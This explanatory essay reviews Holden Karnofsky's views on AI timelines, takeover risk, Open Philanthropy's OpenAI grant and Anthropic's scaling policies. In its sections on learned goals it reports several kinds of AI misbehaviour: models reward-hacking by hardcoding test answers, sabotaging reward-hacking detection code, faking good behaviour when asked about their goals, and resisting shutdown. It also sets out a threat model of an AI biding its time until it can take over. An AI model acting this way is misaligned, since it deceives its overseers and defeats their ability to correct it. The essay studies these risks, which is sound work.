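Karnofsky's later bound has held up better than his earlier one. Nothing has happened to make 2060 look too early. But he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, and a corrected median of 2030 implies a chance that high.

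Davidson's update had also underestimated progress in algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. In her later predictions for 2025, which she reviewed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue. She expected leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion in annualised revenue, and they reached $30.5 billion.

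### How far away PASTA is now

AI soon went well beyond the Minerva results that Karnofsky had called "wild". In 2025, models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, though all of them failed its hardest problem. In January 2026, Cotra expected AI to solve the hardest problem in that year's contest, but thought it probably wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year.

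Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because computers can check proofs and no laboratory experiments are needed. AI research is a better guide to PASTA, since it also involves slow experiments and judgement about what to try. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra described agents that had written a browser and a compiler, with some flaws, which would take a person weeks or months. But these tasks were very precisely specified, and she thought AI was still worse than human researchers at "research judgment" and creativity.

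Long research projects may be less of an obstacle for AI than they seem, because people usually divide them into shorter tasks. Cotra suggests that AI able to finish 80-hour tasks consistently might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Even if AI research were fully automated, the rest of science would remain to be automated.

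By 2022, Cotra had moved her median estimate for transformative AI to 2040. She now works at METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take human experts. In January 2026, she expected the best system at the end of the year to succeed at about half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February, one system had reached about 12 hours, and she then raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

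She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. By this she meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. In January, she thought progress would basically stop if a company tried this. She considered full automation much more likely within three to five years.

Other forecasters now expect earlier dates too. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just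 under 30%. Such estimates can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of short timelines became popular in early 2025, lost favour later that year and returned in early 2026.

Patel argued for a longer wait in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). Human employees become useful over months by picking up context and learning from small mistakes, and he thought language models had no good way to do this. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do in any white-collar work. Such an AI might still fall short of PASTA, but 2032 is four years before 2036, the earliest date in Karnofsky's 2021 forecast.

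## The risk of AI takeover and what Open Philanthropy funded

Karnofsky's fear of an AI takeover starts from training by trial and error, where nobody writes down the system's goals. In the bank-account example he gave Patel, the developer may want honest profit, but the training rewards anything that raises the balance, including fraud that nobody catches. It may therefore produce a system that is very good at raising the balance and indifferent to everything else. This looks like success while the system is weak, but a system more capable than people might drastically disrupt the world to raise the balance. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because that would stop the money.

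This argument holds only if training produces an unintended goal and that goal leads to a grab for power. Karnofsky discussed the second condition in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He saw basically no reason to expect a model to seek power if it only learns to predict the next word, and not much more reason if it is rewarded for short, clearly defined tasks. He worries that developers will eventually want AI that can handle assignments like "make me money", and that in their hurry they will reward the results without checking the methods.

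Patel asked how a mind could be smart enough to disempower humanity but dumb enough to have such a goal. He said that many smart people have complex goals they have thought about carefully. "A lot of them don't," Karnofsky replied. He appealed to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He credited it to Yudkowsky, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. Karnofsky said that many of the things that make him happy aren't profound, and that a person can still pursue such things very intelligently.

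The orthogonality thesis implies only that a highly intelligent system could have a stupid goal. Patel could accept that and still think it unlikely, so he asked whether AI might go through something like human moral progress. Karnofsky saw no particular reason to expect it. He uses "moral progress" to mean changes he considers good, such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, and doesn't believe intelligence makes them inevitable. He thinks much of this progress came from people getting to know others they had feared or stereotyped, which worked because humans have a lot in common. An AI system might reflect just as carefully and arrive at goals with no value to us. This argument is less convincing for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and how they generalise from their training is partly an empirical question.

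### What experiments show about learned goals

By the time of the 2025 interview, there was good evidence that training produces behaviour nobody wanted. Coding models often earned the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. There was much less evidence of power-seeking. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that researchers were looking for models that tried to gather resources and mostly weren't finding any. Some models had done strange things to avoid being shut down, but he thought it was unclear what this meant.

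In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether reward hacking can lead to worse misbehaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on exercises from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those cheats. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, its reasoning in about half of the answers involved pretending to be better behaved than it was.

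Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. Karnofsky had described the same technique that July. Cheating seems to have led to wider misbehaviour mainly when the model learned it as something forbidden.

The study is good evidence that rewarding the wrong behaviour on one task can change a system far beyond that task. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose exercises that allowed them, and because misbehaving on a range of tests is very different from pursuing one goal for months.

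Training a model to behave well in one setting can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that they had trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories of AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Developers who train against a known problem may therefore get a better score without getting a better system.

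Neither experiment would catch a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over. Karnofsky thinks doing nothing is in many ways the best strategy for an AI that wants to do so. If it stayed helpful and honest, people would put it in charge of more and more, and safety researchers would have little evidence of danger to show anyone. He didn't think the models of 2025 were hiding such a plan, because they were too unreliable to conceal one.

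### Why he rejects near-certain doom

Karnofsky told Patel that he knew many people who thought AI with its own goals would almost certainly wipe out humanity. He disagreed, partly because people have usually been too pessimistic about future technology. This argument is weak, because mistaken forecasts of famine are poor evidence about a technology that might act against its makers.

Karnofsky made a better case to 80,000 Hours. Bostrom and others had pictured AI passing the level of a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein in quick succession. Karnofsky thinks events have refuted this picture, because AI had passed the village idiot by 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4, and researchers then had more than two years to study systems that were capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways but too weak to get away with much. If AI stays near human level for even a few months, huge numbers of copies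 could do up to millions of person-years of work on alignment, on measuring the risks, and on ways to enforce agreements between rivals. He argues that the copies wouldn't have to be fully trustworthy, since many people would like to rule the world and most of them do their jobs because they can't.

This plan depends on getting honest safety research from AI systems whose goals are in doubt, and having enough time to check it. Although Karnofsky rejects predictions of doom, in 2025 he gave roughly even odds that things would go well if humanity remained reckless, and scored humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten.

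### What success would look like

When Patel asked for a concrete picture of success, Karnofsky described a future much like the last 200 years. AI systems would behave as intended and serve as tools, no single government or person would control them all, and people would keep getting richer and, he hoped, wiser. He compared himself to someone on a ship in a storm who sees a large, blurry shape ahead. He thought it made sense to steer away from the shape, and much less sense to plan how to train the tiger that might live there.

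Patel didn't see how this could last for thousands of years. He compared it to chimps hoping that humans would be their tools, when the best they could hope for was a nice zoo. Karnofsky suggested that after a century of public debate, some AI systems might have rights and even votes. Patel pointed out that a voter who can be copied could win any election. Karnofsky agreed that someone would have to limit the number of copies, or how many of them could vote. He hoped that a society that had avoided the worst disasters could work it out.

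That does not answer most of Patel's objection. Karnofsky describes how to get through the transition, and relies on wiser people afterwards to decide what humans are for. This is reasonable if the transition really does leave humans able to decide.

Patel then asked what Karnofsky would do if a company were three months from deploying a model that might lead to human-level AI. Much of his answer was "flailing around and freaking out, frankly". He said he would try to put together a test of whether the system was dangerous and, if it was, use the result to argue for a broad slowdown in AI research. He wasn't very optimistic about this. He has since made a similar case for safety standards to 80,000 Hours, arguing that developers should measure a system's risk before deploying it.

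### Paying people to prepare

Philanthropy has historically been good at helping fields grow over decades, so it is badly suited to a three-month emergency. Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to support people early in their careers who would study alignment or AI policy while universities and governments showed little interest. If the crisis came 10, 20 or 50 years later, the world would have experts who had spent their working lives on it. If transformative AI were 500 years away, he told Patel, he would be inclined to ignore it and just try to make the world wiser and more robust. The shorter forecasts of 2026 therefore weaken the case for slow field-building, but they make the people it has already trained more valuable.

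Open Philanthropy kept paying for other things, such as malaria nets and scientific research. Karnofsky thought the share going to AI should rise as transformative AI looked more likely and closer. He expected the long-run effects of ordinary aid to mostly disappear in the transition to transformative AI, but said that nothing would erase the better lives that aid had given people.

Karnofsky cited the Enlightenment, which preceded the Industrial Revolution, as a precedent for this kind of preparation. In an unpublished blog post he drafted about it, one character wonders what a government owes its citizens, and another finds the question hopelessly esoteric and asks why the first isn't helping the poor. Karnofsky more or less accepted Patel's point that Enlightenment thinkers hadn't foreseen industrialization, and said that John Locke did his work because it seemed worth doing at any time.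 Getting AI to behave as intended is also worth doing at any time, and matters much more if this is the crucial century.

That is a good defence of alignment research, but it applies only to work whose value doesn't depend on the forecast, and the example omits history's less successful esoteric thinkers.

Patel also asked whether sufficiently high stakes could justify breaking the law. Karnofsky said he had never faced such a choice and wasn't confident enough in his views to let ends justify means. He argued that people who used force for a greater goal look much worse in history than people who tried to be helpful. He borrows from Bostrom the idea of treating his conflicting moral views as members of a parliament who have to reach a deal they can all live with. He therefore looks for actions that are very good on one view and not too bad on the others. The grant to OpenAI is the hardest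 test of that rule, because its critics think it helped to bring about the danger it was supposed to reduce.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Karnofsky and Patel both dated the OpenAI grant to 2016, but Open Philanthropy published it in March 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit less than two years old. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing to give it $10 million a year for three years. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

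Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what the money would pay for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with a leading developer to be useful in many possible situations. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance, which was probably the boldest part of its reasoning.

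Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties at the end of its page on the grant to OpenAI. Earlier on the page, it explained that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations largely on the views of its technical advisers, but it didn't say which ones.

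Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed with people who thought the seat was cheap at 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. He argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so later donors would take it as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety. One reader replied that pledges are not the same as money in the bank. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he thought made AI riskier.

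Patel raised the criticism that the grant sped up AI and left less time to prepare. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, rejected this on the Effective Altruism Forum. He saw effectively no chance that the lack of a grant would have stopped OpenAI from starting. Without it, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and set up its for-profit company sooner than it did in 2019. He even hoped the grant had slowed things down.

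Moskovitz is not a neutral judge, but his account is plausible because OpenAI had other rich backers. It still doesn't answer Hoffman. The less the money mattered, the larger the endorsement's share of OpenAI's gain must have been, and an endorsement can also speed up AI if it persuades talented people who worry about the risks to work at OpenAI.

Karnofsky agreed with Patel that faster progress is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a say in early decisions. His verdict on the grant is garbled in the published transcript, where he denies that it was "one of the better grants" and then adds "not one of the worse ones". He most likely meant that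 it was one of the better ones, since he had just listed its benefits and next turned to grants that hadn't worked out.

Outsiders can't easily check this. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but Moskovitz wasn't sure what else he could legally share. Any harms from the grant are speculative and most of its benefits are confidential, so it's hard to justify a confident verdict either way.

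### What became of the board seat

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei, which gave him a conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Open Philanthropy mentions no right to choose a successor in its account of the grant, so any influence it still had depended on whom the other directors would accept.

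In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune (2024) reported her later explanation that, after years of innocuous-sounding explanations from Altman, "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Altman returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out. That is a serious problem for a grant whose main purpose was to influence governance, though it doesn't show that the seat achieved nothing in the four years Karnofsky held it.

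OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a large stake in the corporation and still controls it, and the committee responsible for safety belongs to the Foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano, one of the housemates in the 2017 disclosure, joined both boards and that committee in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on AI. He now has a formal say in OpenAI's safety decisions, though Open Philanthropy's money did not buy him that role.

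### Caution at a company that competes

Karnofsky told Patel that people who become convinced of AI's importance tend to jump to wanting someone they trust to build it first. He called this the competition frame. In what he called the caution frame, all developers work together to avoid building something that spins out of control. He considered both important, but was less excited than most newcomers about picking a favourite company and "helping them race ahead".

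Patel objected using Karnofsky's own comparison of ideas to gold. If each discovery is harder than the last, he argued, the second-best company should be close behind the leader, and a small push could put the more careful of the two ahead. Karnofsky replied that the comparison implies only that early finds make later ones harder, and that one miner can still reach the gold long before another.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. His wife is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in its success, and he accepts that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. Much of his work is on the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets out the protections it should have before its models reach particular abilities. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company should make it hard to trick the model into helping.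 He also works out which dangers the company should prepare for, and hoped to persuade it to plan for people using AI to seize power.

Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals to have the influence Karnofsky wants, so this looks a lot like the competition frame. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that critics wrongly imagine a race between companies that would all like to slow down but can't trust one another. He thinks too many developers don't believe in the dangers or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He argues that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, whereas a company at the frontier can make safety measures cheap enough for others to copy and show the world what the strongest models do.

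This argument depends on his reading of other people's motives, and he admits he would have "egg on [his] face" if they secretly wanted to slow down. It also gives a careful company a reason to keep racing in almost any circumstances, since there will nearly always be a less careful competitor. When the interviewer asked what would make him stop, Karnofsky said he would do so if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether a pause might prompt governments or rivals to act.

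He had helped to develop such policies in 2023 with Christiano and METR, and says that the group never meant them as promises to stop regardless of what competitors did. The original materials let a company go ahead if its rivals did, provided it was open about this. He wanted the policies to push companies into preparing and to give regulators something to borrow. They partly succeeded, he says, and Anthropic's security team got more staff because of its policy. But many people took the commitments as ironclad, and by July 2025 he wanted the next version to drop the commitments to pause unilaterally.

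Anthropic did so in February 2026, arguing on much the same grounds that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its promise just as the promise was becoming relevant. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Karnofsky's reasoning explains why the old promise was a poor one, but a promise that a company can revise when it becomes hard to keep offers outsiders little protection. He had more or less said so himself when he advised people to judge an AI company by its whole record or not to trust one at all.

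Twelve days later, Anthropic slowed down without any such promise. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That fits Karnofsky's claim that one company can't slow the field much, though the extra work on security and alignment could still make Anthropic's next model safer.
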